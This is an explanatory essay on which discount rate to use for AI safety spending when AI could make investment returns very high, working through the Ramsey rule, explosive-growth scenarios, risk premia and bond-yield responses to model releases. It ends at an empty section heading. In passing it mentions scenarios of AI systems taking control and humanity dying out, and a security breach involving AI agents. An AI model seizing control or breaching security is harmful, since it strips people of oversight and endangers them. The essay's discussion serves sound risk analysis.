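# Opportunity cost of capital and social time preference when AI makes investment returns very high

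## The two rates and why they can differ

The opportunity cost of capital is the return an owner gives up by spending money instead of investing it. The social rate of time preference is how much less a society values an extra dollar of consumption for each year it is delayed. Economists have long disagreed about which rate a government should use to judge projects that cost money now and bring benefits later. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises this question in a new setting. Suppose a foundation or a government has a billion dollars. It can spend the money this year on work that makes an AI catastrophe less likely, or it can buy shares in companies that build data centres. At a return of 5% a year, the billion grows to $1.6 billion in ten years. At 20%, a rate chosen only for illustration, it grows to $6.2 billion. The question is whether, at that higher return, the safety work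 must be worth $6.2 billion in ten years to justify paying for it now.

That depends on what makes up the 20% and how much an extra dollar will still matter in an economy where such returns are common.

### What counts as AI safety spending

AI safety spending is whatever people give up to make an AI catastrophe less likely or less harmful. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, splits a person's income y into consumption c and safety spending x, so that c + x = y, and lets the probability of extinction fall as x rises. This spending need not involve a payment. Jones's precedent is the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States "spent" about 4% of its yearly output against a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, mostly because people stayed home and did less business. Nobody in the model can invest income, so safety spending involves no forgone investment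 return.

Safety research can require both money and computing power. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. A chip that runs safety experiments cannot train a more capable model at the same time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for computing in 2026 at about $50 billion. Devoting 1% of that to safety research would cost around $500 million.

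The third form is delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that developers must also slow the growth of their models' abilities. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the fit between what a model does and what its developers intend). He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The lost benefits don't appear as spending, but they can be large. If the postponed model would have brought benefits at a steady rate, a six-week delay loses about 12% of a year's benefits.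 The loss from each week of delay grows as AI earns more.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Pure time preference, written ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which well-being, as opposed to money, counts for less only because it comes later. Someone with a ρ of 1% minds a one-day toothache thirty years from now about a quarter less than an equally painful one this year, while someone with a ρ of zero minds the two equally.

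Income does affect the consumption discount rate, r_c, which is the yearly rate at which an extra unit of consumption loses value with delay. Suppose the person with a ρ of zero earns $30,000 now and expects to earn $60,000 in thirty years. An extra $100 would buy her a winter coat today, but only a slightly better restaurant meal in thirty years. She would rather have the $100 now, even though she cares about her older self exactly as much as her present one.

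The return on capital, r_i, is what an extra unit of investment earns per year, before tax and after depreciation. For example, a baker buys a $1,000 oven that adds $150 a year to the bakery's income after wages and ingredients. The oven loses $100 a year in value through wear, so the return is $50 a year, or 5%. That return depends on the oven and the price of bread, not on how patient the baker is.

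The usual names for these rates are easy to confuse. As *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) notes, economists also call pure time preference the "utility discount rate", and they call the consumption discount rate the "social discount rate" or "social rate of time preference". "Time preference" therefore appears in the names of two different quantities, and a society with no pure time preference can still have a social rate of time preference of 3%. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the return on capital the "social opportunity cost of capital" in its guidelines for economic analysis.

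### The Ramsey rule

The link between pure time preference and the consumption discount rate goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey. It takes two steps.

The first step uses diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each extra dollar adds less to well-being as people get richer. Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−η), where c is consumption and η (eta), the elasticity of marginal utility, sets how fast the value falls as consumption rises. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if η = 1, and about 35% as much if η = 1.5. If consumption per person grows by 2% in a year and η = 1.5, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 3%, since 1.02^(−1.5) ≈ 0.97. In general, growth at rate g lowers the value of an extra dollar by about η × g a year.

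The second step adds pure time preference. If ρ is 1%, next year's well-being counts for 1% less on top of the 3%, so an extra dollar next year is worth about 4% less than an extra dollar today. A person who gives up a dollar now must get back about $1.04 next year to be just as well off. EPA writes this break-even condition as

u′(c_t) = e^(r − ρ) × u′(c_{t+1}),

where u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar at consumption c, and r is the lowest return that makes the sacrifice worthwhile. Taking logarithms gives the Ramsey rule:

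r_c = ρ + ηg, which in this case is 1% + 1.5 × 2% = 4%.

Three of those four percentage points come from people getting richer and only one from impatience. The growth term can turn negative. If consumption shrank by 2% a year, the same person would have a discount rate of −2% and would give up a dollar today for 98 cents in the poorer year ahead. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) points out that the rule therefore discounts futures with low consumption less than prosperous ones.

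Data can inform η and g, but nobody can observe ρ directly, so analysts either choose it on principle or pick the value that makes a model fit other evidence. The best-known dispute over ρ is in climate economics. Nicholas Stern used 0.1% in 2007, for ethical reasons, whereas William Nordhaus used 1.5% in 2008, fitting it and other parameters to consumption growth. Well-being a century away keeps about 90% of its weight at 0.1%, but less than a quarter at 1.5%. The British government combines a ρ of 1.5% with an η of 1 and growth of 2% to get a rate of 3.5%. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026) uses this example to show how completely the result depends on the assumptions. Recent American work on climate damage instead starts with a near-term target rate of 2% and solves for the parameters, which gives a ρ of 0.20% and an η of 1.24.

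### Why the rates meet in a frictionless economy

Saving pulls the return on capital and the consumption discount rate together, though nothing in their definitions makes them equal. Suppose ovens earn 5% while the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 4%. Each dollar people move from consumption into ovens then returns $1.05 next year, when $1.04 would have been enough, so they save more. They consume less now and more later, which raises g and therefore the discount rate. The extra saving also adds ovens, and each new one earns less than the last. People stop increasing their saving when the two rates meet, at perhaps 4.5%. If ovens earned less than the discount rate, people would save less and the adjustment would run in reverse.

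*Why wait?* (2026) derives this result in the standard model of capital accumulation. Once consumption per person has stopped growing, the return on capital before depreciation equals pure time preference plus an allowance for depreciation and population growth. While consumption per person is still growing, the return must also cover the growth term, ηg.

The equality therefore depends on people being able to act without obstacles, and real economies have many. EPA lists the conditions it requires (perfect and complete capital markets, no distortions, no uncertainty) and says that such markets do not exist. Economists call the resulting gap between r_i and r_c a wedge.

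### What drives a wedge between them

Taxes are the simplest reason the two rates differ. In EPA's example, an investment earns 5% before tax and the government takes 40% of the return, leaving savers with 3%. They save until 3% is just enough to compensate them for waiting, so their consumption discount rate is 3% while the return on capital is 5%. Society as a whole still gets the full 5%, because the government collects the other two percentage points and can spend them on something people value.

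Risk widens the measured gap between the two rates. Shares tend to fall sharply in recessions, when their owners are already short of money, so people hold them only if they pay more on average than a safe bond. This extra return is the risk premium. A measured return of 8% might consist of 3% for waiting and 5% for bearing risk, and only the 3% is comparable with r_c in the Ramsey rule above. EPA warns that observed returns contain a risk premium of unknown size, and that a private risk need not be a risk for society. For example, when two firms compete for one contract, each faces a serious risk of losing it, but the work gets done whichever firm wins.

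Market power has a similar effect. A firm with few rivals holds back investment because more output would lower the price of everything it sells, so it stops building while another plant would still produce more than savers require. Its accounts also mix the earnings of its plants with profits from weak competition, and therefore overstate what one more plant would earn. Even without market power, firms make their most profitable investments first, so the average return that statisticians measure probably exceeds the return on the next dollar.

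Limits on saving and borrowing can also make the two rates differ. A student who expects a high salary would like to consume some of it now, but few banks lend against future earnings. Her personal discount rate is therefore above the market rate, so this gap can be in the opposite direction from the one that taxes cause. Broughel (2021), in *Rehabilitating the Opportunity Cost of Capital in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, mentions these constraints, as well as future generations, who cannot trade at all and whose wishes carry little or no weight when the living decide how much to save. If a society cares more about its descendants than its savers do in their private decisions, its consumption discount rate should be lower than any rate in the bond market.

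In ordinary times, the gap between the two rates is typically a few percentage points. EPA reports studies that put government borrowing rates, a common stand-in for the consumption discount rate, between 1.5% and 4%, and estimates of the return on capital between 4.5% and 8%. Some of the gap is risk premium. Part of it also comes from how the rates are measured. Harberger and Jenkins (2015) explain in *Musings on the Social Discount Rate* that the return on capital should be measured before tax and the rate of time preference after tax.

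### Present value, and two ways to choose the rate

A difference of a few percentage points matters because returns compound. A dollar that earns r a year, with all earnings reinvested, becomes (1 + r)^t dollars after t years. Calculating present value reverses this, so a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B / (1 + r)^t today.

EPA gives the example of a $5 billion benefit that arrives in thirty years. It is worth $3.71 billion today at a discount rate of 1%, $2.06 billion at 3%, $657 million at 7% and $287 million at 10%. A safety programme that costs $1 billion now and brings that benefit is therefore worth about twice its cost at 3%, but less than its cost at 7%. The choice of rate matters far more if the benefit arrives in a hundred years, because it is then worth $260 million today at 3% and only $5.8 million at 7%.

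The same arithmetic shows why the gap between the two rates matters more than the height of the return. A billion dollars that earns 4% for thirty years grows to $3.24 billion, and if people also discount at 4%, that sum is worth exactly one billion today. The present value is also one billion if both rates are 20%. But if the billion earns 7%, with every dollar of the return reinvested, and people discount at 3%, its present value is $3.1 billion. Spending the money on something else therefore costs society more than a billion only when the return exceeds the discount rate.

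Two traditions in cost-benefit analysis deal with this gap differently. The social opportunity cost tradition discounts a project's benefits at the return on capital, or at an average that gives it a large weight, so that a project must outperform the investment it replaces. The social time preference tradition discounts everything at the consumption rate and, where a project displaces investment, makes a separate correction that Broughel describes as a conversion factor. American practice has long used both rates. In 2003 the White House budget office told agencies to use 3% as a measure of time preference and 7% as a measure of the return on capital. A draft revision in 2023 proposed a default of 1.7%, which Cordes, one of its peer reviewers, thought falsely precise and possibly too low. The budget office rescinded the final version in early 2025 and restored the 2003 guidance (*Comparing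 the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2025). Its regulatory review office, OIRA, now applies 7% when it adds up the costs and savings of federal rules (*Accounting Methods under EO 14192*).

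## How explosive growth raises both rates

The 3% and 7% discount rates in American guidance come from decades in which the economy grew by about 2% or 3% a year. Advanced AI could make growth much faster. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses Tom Davidson's 2021 threshold for "explosive growth", which is world output rising by at least 30% a year, about ten times the usual pace. At that rate an economy doubles in less than three years, compared with thirty-five years at 2%. Such growth would raise the return on capital if machines could take over the work that people do. It would also raise the consumption discount rate, because people would soon be much richer.

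### When machines replace workers

A baker with one oven gains a good deal from a second. She gains little from a tenth, because she has no time to fill it. The standard formula for an economy with this problem is

Y = B × K^α × L^(1−α),

where Y is yearly output, K is capital, L is the number of workers, B is the level of technology, and α (alpha) is about one third. An extra dollar of capital adds αY/K to yearly output, so the return on capital is

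r_i = αY/K − d,

where d is the share of capital that wears out each year. If K doubles while the workforce and technology stay the same, output rises by only 26%, and Y/K falls by 37%. A dollar of capital that used to add 10 cents a year now adds 6.3 cents. With d at 5%, the return drops from 5% to 1.3%.

Now suppose robots can do all the baking, and also all the work of building ovens and more robots. The number of workers no longer limits output. Twice as many machines make twice as much bread, and the formulas become

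Y = A × K and r_i = A − d,

where A is the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year. The return no longer depends on how much capital there is. To take numbers only for illustration, if A is 40 cents and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the return is 30%. It is still 30% after the stock of machines has grown a thousandfold.

This can happen even if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) say it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use machines instead of people. Adding capital can keep an economy growing by itself only if this elasticity is far enough above 1. At 1 or below, technology must also make workers more productive. AI could push the economy past that point because factories can produce more computers per person every year, while the number of human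 brains per person is fixed. Output growth could then rise towards the growth rate of computing hardware. Growiec and Prettner put that rate at 20% to 30% a year, which reaches Davidson's threshold only at the top of the range.

Chow and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who found that growth and workers' share of income vary widely across models, depending on the role AI plays. In some standard models with human-level AI, output becomes infinite in finite time. Such extreme results usually require AI to do research as well, so that A rises along with K and the return keeps climbing. The formula with a constant A is a middle case, in which the return stays high. Growiec and Prettner consider infinite output physically impossible, but a strong acceleration possible.

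### Putting 30% growth into the Ramsey rule

The consumption side needs only the rule r_c = ρ + ηg. With pure time preference of 1%, it gives these discount rates:

| η | Growth of 2% | Growth of 30% | Growth of 30%, exact yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 31% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 46% | 50% |
| 2 | 5% | 61% | 71% |

The last column differs because ηg is an accurate approximation only when growth is slow. If consumption rises by 30% in a year and η is 2, an extra dollar loses 41% of its value, since 1.3^(−2) ≈ 0.59. Someone who gives up a dollar now needs $1.71 next year to be just as well off.

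Choosing an η of 2 rather than 1 raises the discount rate by two percentage points in ordinary times, but by thirty or forty during explosive growth. Economists have not settled on a value. Chow and colleagues report that models usually assume the equivalent of an η between 0.5 and 5. At 30% growth, the Ramsey rule gives discount rates of 16% and 151% for those two values.

η may also change when the economy changes so much. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that growth brings better and new goods as well as more of the old ones. Televisions, for example, became far better as well as cheaper. If a dollar in twenty years can buy a treatment that adds a decade of healthy life, people might want to save more for that time, however rich they expect to be. Chow and colleagues accept this argument and cite a model by Trammell in which new goods keep the value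 of an extra dollar high forever, so faster growth does not raise the discount rate.

If η is constant, saving links the two sides of the economy, but not quite as it did with ovens. There, more saving lowered the return until it met the discount rate. With Y = AK the return does not fall, so the discount rate has to do all the moving. People save more as long as the return exceeds their discount rate, the extra saving makes consumption grow faster, and faster growth raises the discount rate. This stops when

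g = (A − d − ρ) / η.

With the illustrative return of 30% and a ρ of 1%, consumption grows by 29% a year if η is 1, but only by 14.5% if η is 2. With an η of 2, people would choose 30% growth only if the return were about 61%. To grow at 29%, the economy must invest 39 of every 40 cents it produces. If people save less than that, whether because of taxes or because they are unwilling to consume so little, the return on capital stays above the discount rate.

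### Extinction risk as part of the discount rate

A benefit next year is worth nothing to people if humanity does not survive until then. If the probability of extinction is m a year, a dollar of benefit next year has only a 1 − m chance of reaching anyone, and a benefit in t years has a chance of (1 − m)^t. For small m this works like an addition to pure time preference:

r_c = ρ + m + ηg.

Chow and colleagues include the risk, m, in ρ. Keeping the two separate is clearer because ρ is a judgment about how much future well-being should count, while m is a fact about the world that people can change, and safety spending is meant to change it.

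For plausible risks, m adds much less than growth does. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Chow and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI leads to extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 1 percentage point a year. Raising growth from 2% to 30% adds 28 points when η is 1.

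The timing of the risk also matters. Growiec and Prettner distinguish between scenarios in which humanity dies out immediately after AI systems take control and those in which extinction comes years later. If the whole 10% risk falls in a single year, every benefit after that year loses a tenth of its expected value once, and the discount rate then returns to normal. A 10% risk every year would leave a benefit fifty years away with about 0.5% of its value, even before discounting for growth or impatience.

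Extinction risk raises r_c at a given growth rate, but it may raise the return on capital by less. People who doubt that they will live to spend their savings save less. In an economy with diminishing returns, capital then becomes scarcer and earns more. With Y = AK, the return stays at A − d and growth slows instead. In the example with a 30% return and an η of 1, a yearly extinction risk of 5% lowers growth from 29% to 24%, and both rates remain at 30%.

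The evidence that people respond to danger in this way comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS therapy in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around sixty years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues, who collected these studies, acknowledge that lower saving by people at risk does not prove that interest rates would rise across a whole economy.

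### Do interest rates follow expected growth?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this theory to argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. Such investors would expect to be either very rich or dead, and both are reasons to save less now. In their original 2023 post, they set ρ at 1% and η at 1 and calculated that a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would take the real rate from 3% to 31%. The real rate had never been above 5% in the data they examined. Their calculation covers only the supply of savings. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin adds that companies borrowing to build data centres also push rates up by increasing the demand for savings.

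The argument depends on whether interest rates rise with expected growth, and earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes the latest version of Chow and colleagues' paper, from June 2026, which compares countries and finds that medium-term real rates are higher where forecasters expect more growth, and also where more growth later occurs. Andrews and Farboodi attribute the conflict with earlier studies to those studies' use of shorter-term interest rates and different measures of inflation.

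In the 2023 version, Chow and colleagues measured real rates directly from government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. For countries without such bonds, they subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. They took growth expectations from a survey of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

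That supports the direction of the theory more than its numbers. If the half-point response held at much higher growth, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would add about fifteen points to the real rate, roughly half of what the calibration implies. Errors in measuring expected growth probably make the estimated response too small, but no country in the data came near 30% growth over a decade, so nobody can check the response at that rate. The San Francisco Fed's *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?* also describes a case that does not fit the theory, in which private forecasters cut their expectations for long-run growth without changing their projections for the real short-term rate. AI news has not had the predicted effect so far either. Andrews and Farboodi found that US bond yields fell around major model releases, and Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or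 Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, found a similar fall in estimates of the long-run real rate.

### Discounting over a path

A discount rate of 30% sounds as if it would make anything fifty years away worthless. That would be true only if the rate stayed at 30% for fifty years. When the rate changes, the number by which to divide a benefit in year t is the product of all the yearly factors up to then:

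(1 + r_1) × (1 + r_2) × … × (1 + r_t).

Suppose growth is 30% for ten years and 2% for the following forty. With an η of 1 and no pure time preference, the discount rates are also 30% and then 2%. Discounting a benefit in year 50 divides it by 13.8 for the first decade and by 2.2 for the next four, or by about 30 in total, so a benefit of $30 billion in year 50 is worth about $1 billion today. Applying the 30% rate to all fifty years would divide the benefit by about 500,000.

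The factor of 30 arises because people in year 50 consume 30 times as much as people today, so with an η of 1 an extra dollar is worth a thirtieth as much to them. In general, without pure time preference, the divisor is the ratio of future to present consumption raised to the power η. It is about 170 if η is 1.5 and about 930 if η is 2. For a given level of consumption in year 50, the divisor is the same however quickly people reached that level.

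The timing of the boom matters for benefits that arrive before year 50. If the boom comes in the last ten of the fifty years instead of the first ten, the divisor for year 50 is still 30, but a benefit in year 10 is divided by 1.2 rather than 13.8. Anyone who discounts the results of safety work therefore needs a forecast of when explosive growth starts and how long it lasts, which is harder to get than a single interest rate.

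The same arithmetic applies to the money a funder could have invested. A dollar that earns 30% a year for ten years and then 2% a year for forty grows to about $30, which is worth one dollar today if people discount at the same rates over the same years.

### What could hold the rates down or pull them apart

Bottlenecks could stop the acceleration altogether. Growiec and Prettner name energy, the power grid, cooling and the limits to shrinking chips, and then assume that enough investment overcomes them. If it doesn't, extra chips add little output, for example because there is no electricity to run them. The return on chips then falls, output grows more slowly, and the discount rate falls too. A few tasks that only people can do would have the same effect if everything else depended on them.

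Slow construction, by contrast, can make returns look higher than they are for a new investor. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion to build, loses a tenth of its value each year and brings in $400 million a year after running costs, for a return of 30%. If builders can finish only a few centres a year, investors will compete for them, and the price of a finished one may rise to $2 billion. The same $400 million is then 20% of the price, or 10% after depreciation. People who already owned data centres have become rich, but a foundation that buys in now earns 10%. Slow construction also keeps consumption from growing quickly. Andrews and Farboodi mention that good news about the future can also lead firms to delay investment if they cannot reverse it and are unsure of its prospects, which lowers the demand for capital today.

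Even if output grows at 30% a year, consumption may grow more slowly, because a boom that runs on investment needs a growing share of output for new machines. Suppose investment rises from 25% to 60% of output over ten years of 30% growth. Output becomes 13.8 times as large, but consumption only 7.4 times, which is growth of about 22% a year. The g in the Ramsey rule is growth in consumption, whereas forecasts of AI's economic effects are mostly about output. With an η of 1 and a ρ of 1%, the rule gives 23% in this example, rather than the 31% implied by output growth.

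Uncertainty lowers the discount rate further. People who might become poorer save as a precaution, because an extra dollar would be worth most to them in exactly that case. If growth is uncertain and its possible values follow a bell curve, Chow and colleagues show that the rule gains a third term:

r_c = ρ + ηg − ½ × η² × Var,

where g is now average growth and Var is its variance. Take average growth of 10%, a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and an η of 2. The growth term is 20% and the precautionary term is 18%, so with a ρ of 1% the discount rate is only 3%, no higher than in an ordinary economy. The average return on capital could still be far above that, although much of the difference would be a risk premium. These numbers are extreme, but a technology that could bring either abundance or disaster makes extreme uncertainty easier to imagine than usual.

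The last obstacle is that most households may not share the gains. If AI replaces workers, wage earners' consumption could stagnate while the owners of machines become enormously rich. Wage earners would then have no reason to save less, and some reason to save more. In a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free rate falls to near zero and the extra return on shares grows from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi describe another model, by Ricardo Caballero, in which the gains go to wealthy households that save most of what they get. Their savings push interest rates down and help fund more investment in AI.

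Chow and colleagues think the inequality objection is overrated. Asset prices depend mostly on people who own a lot of assets, and if those people expect to be very rich, their wish to consume more now will set the interest rate. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. But the first reply is about market prices, and a government or foundation choosing a discount rate needs to know how much an extra dollar will help the people who receive it. If a worker's consumption is the same in ten years as it is now, an extra dollar will help her just as much then, however rich the owners of data centres have become. The growth term is therefore zero for a benefit that reaches people like her, even though the capital that could have paid for it may be earning 30%.

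## What a high return on AI investment consists of

When a foundation gives up an investment that earns 20% a year, society may lose less than that. Part of the return may pay the owner for bearing risk. Part of it may be income that a rival or a worker would otherwise have earned. The investment may also harm people who own no share of it.

Past returns are a poor guide to future returns. Horwich (2026) reports in the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that the S&P 500 share index rose by 80% between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late July 2026, led by technology companies associated with AI. That is about 17% a year. But a rise caused by good news is a one-time gain for people who already own the shares, and someone who buys at the new price should expect a lower return.

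### What companies need to earn on AI capital

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the building. Their combined investment rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027, equal to nearly a fifth of US private investment, although the companies spend some of it abroad.

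Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a real return of 15% on AI capital, a figure they take from the asset manager Vanguard, and 5% on other capital. Servers last about four years, so a quarter of the AI capital wears out every year. A dollar of AI capital must therefore produce 40 cents a year to be worth buying, compared with 12 cents for a dollar of other capital.

Even in such a boom, the next dollar invested earns only 15% in their model, because companies keep building until the return has fallen to what investors require. The size of the boom can be used to estimate how much more productive managers think AI has become. If $155 billion a year was just enough to replace a quarter of the AI capital in 2022, the stock was worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the five companies spend $2,452 billion, which is enough to replace worn-out equipment and make the stock about 2.7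 times as large. With diminishing returns, that much more capital can earn the same 15% only if AI has also become about 2.7 times as productive.

The return can be far higher for a while. Right after the jump in productivity, before anyone has built more, a dollar of AI capital in this model produces 77 cents a year instead of 40. After subtracting wear, the return is 52%. Those who already own the equipment earn this return until new building brings it back down to 15%.

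All of this assumes that the companies, taken together, are not wasting their money. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom may be a bubble, like the rush to lay fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, in which case the true return is below 15% and could be negative.

### Payment for bearing risk

Investors can get about 3% after inflation from the US government. One reason they would require 15% on AI investment is that nobody knows how far AI will go. Wachter and Wachter represent this uncertainty as a series of rare booms, each of which multiplies productivity in the AI sector by 2.7. They give a further boom a 50% chance in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030. In their model, AI adds about 5% to output by 2030 with no further boom, 20% with one and 58% with two. After 2030 the chance of a boom falls to 4% a year, a figure they derive from share prices.

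An asset that pays off in a boom pays when its owner is already rich, so people hold it only if it pays well on average. The model gives these rates for investors with a risk aversion of 3, which is a moderate value:

| Case | Safe real rate | Extra return on shares |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| No further boom by 2030 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| One further boom | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Two further booms | 4.2% | 1.0% |
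| AI is the whole economy | 4.2% | 3.5% |

According to the paper's summary, AI raises the safe rate by about half a percentage point and the extra return on shares by about three points. The three-point increase holds only in the last row, where AI has taken over the whole economy. The model projects that AI sectors will make up between 8% and 39% of output in 2030, and at those sizes the extra return rises by at most 0.6 points.

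The three points in the last row come from a possible jump in consumption. Each year there is a 4% chance that consumption rises by 93%, which adds 3.7 percentage points to expected growth. With a risk aversion of 3, people who consume 93% more value an extra dollar 86% less. Investors therefore discount 86% of the 3.7 points, or about 3.2 points, because the money comes when they hardly need it. That part of the return is not a free gain to society either, because a funder who gives it up loses money mostly in futures where people are rich.

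The size of this premium is uncertain. Without AI, shares earn an extra return of only 0.4% in the model, although Wachter and Wachter use 5% when they work with actual share prices. They concede that economists poorly understand how risk determines these rates, so the changes in the table are more reliable than the levels.

The risk premium could also be negative. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, considers people who stand to lose their income to AI. For them, a share in an AI company works like insurance, because it pays when their wages disappear. Founders and early investors own much of the equity in AI companies, so people buy the few listed AI shares and accept a lower return on them. Extinction risk weakens this effect, because humanity is most likely to die out in the same futures in which AI is powerful enough to make its owners very rich. If Chen is right, more of a high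 AI return must come from something other than the risk premium.

### What happens to bond yields when AI improves

Government bonds can be used to look at the return without the risk. They pay the same whether AI companies succeed or fail, so their yields include no AI profits and little compensation for AI risk. The theory linking growth to interest rates implies that these yields should rise on good news about AI.

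Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. From 30 trading days before a release to 30 days after it, long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. That is a large move for such a liquid market, and much of it came in the two or three weeks before the release, when some outsiders already had access to the models.

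With only 30 dates, the result could well be due to chance. Andrews and Farboodi therefore drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and checked how often these produced changes as extreme as the real ones. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that this happened about 4% of the time when they counted 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% when they counted 30. A second test, which shifts the bond data in time instead of drawing new dates, gave 8% and 15%, so on its own this evidence is suggestive at best.

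The result is stronger when good news is separated from bad. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when a general AI system will arrive, and their median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases with good news. Random dates produced changes this extreme in fewer than 1% of cases with the shorter window and 4% with the longer one. Yields showed no clear change around the 13 disappointing releases.

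Yields fall on good news but, oddly, don't rise on bad news, perhaps because the bad news was not very bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of half a percentage point even around the 13 disappointing releases. Neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chip maker Nvidia moved in a clearly unusual way around the releases, which is also puzzling because one would expect AI news to matter more to Nvidia than to the US Treasury.

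### Competing explanations for the fall in yields

In the standard theory, lower yields mean that investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering). Each release would have to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year to explain the average fall in yields. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points, most of the normal growth rate in rich countries. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large and turn to other explanations.

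Two of these are the models by Caleb Maresca and Ricardo Caballero from the discussion of explosive growth. In them, yields can fall while the economy speeds up because most of the gains go to shareholders or wealthy savers.

A third explanation is that US government bonds would become safer, because faster growth would bring in more tax and make the debt easier to carry. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra points of growth a year would cut American debt from about 120% of yearly output to 65% over thirty years, compared with a future without AI. They think this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of a rise in the safe rate. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against an American default, which should fall if this explanation is right, changed little around the releases.

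These explanations have different consequences for a funder, and the bond data cannot show which is right. If AI makes government debt safer, lower yields are not evidence of how much people value future consumption. If ordinary households expect to gain little from AI, the low yield is a reasonable discount rate for benefits that reach them.

### Where safe rates stand now

Real yields have nonetheless risen. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), ten-year US bonds yielded 2.91% above inflation on 2 December. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) showed in September that most of the year's increase in ten-year yields came from real yields rather than expected inflation.

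Economists also estimate the neutral rate, the short-term real rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slows down. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, many estimates for the United States have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. To find out why, they added up the changes in four such estimates over the three days around each important piece of news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI releases. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and news from the Federal Reserve accounted for none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Their AI dates are nearly the same as those of Andrews and Farboodi, so the two papers are not independent evidence that AI news lowers rates.

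Policymakers disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the neutral rate because companies will want more capital and households that expect higher wages will save less. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, and the former governor Stephen Miran argue that AI expands what the economy can produce, which would let the central bank keep rates lower without causing inflation.

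In a 2026 column for Reuters, Mike Dolan reports that Barclays and the Institute of International Finance share Barr's conclusion. He also quotes the economist Dario Perkins, who doubts it. Perkins points out that estimates of the neutral rate have moved closely with workers' share of income. That share is still falling, and Perkins thinks it must recover for yields to stay high.

The effect on the whole economy is still modest. Horwich reports that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of American output since 2018, because housing investment fell while AI investment rose. The neutral rate depends on consumption growth, and technology makes up only 7% of consumption, compared with about 15% of output. In EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026), the economist Tom Lawler compares three models that attribute much of this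 year's rise in Treasury yields to expectations about short-term rates. Those expectations could reflect a higher neutral rate or a central bank fighting inflation.

The level of the return matters more than its cause when deciding how much to spend on safety. People lend to the government at about 3% a year, while Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital must earn 15%, so only about 3 of those 15 percentage points compensate for waiting.

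### Gains taken from others

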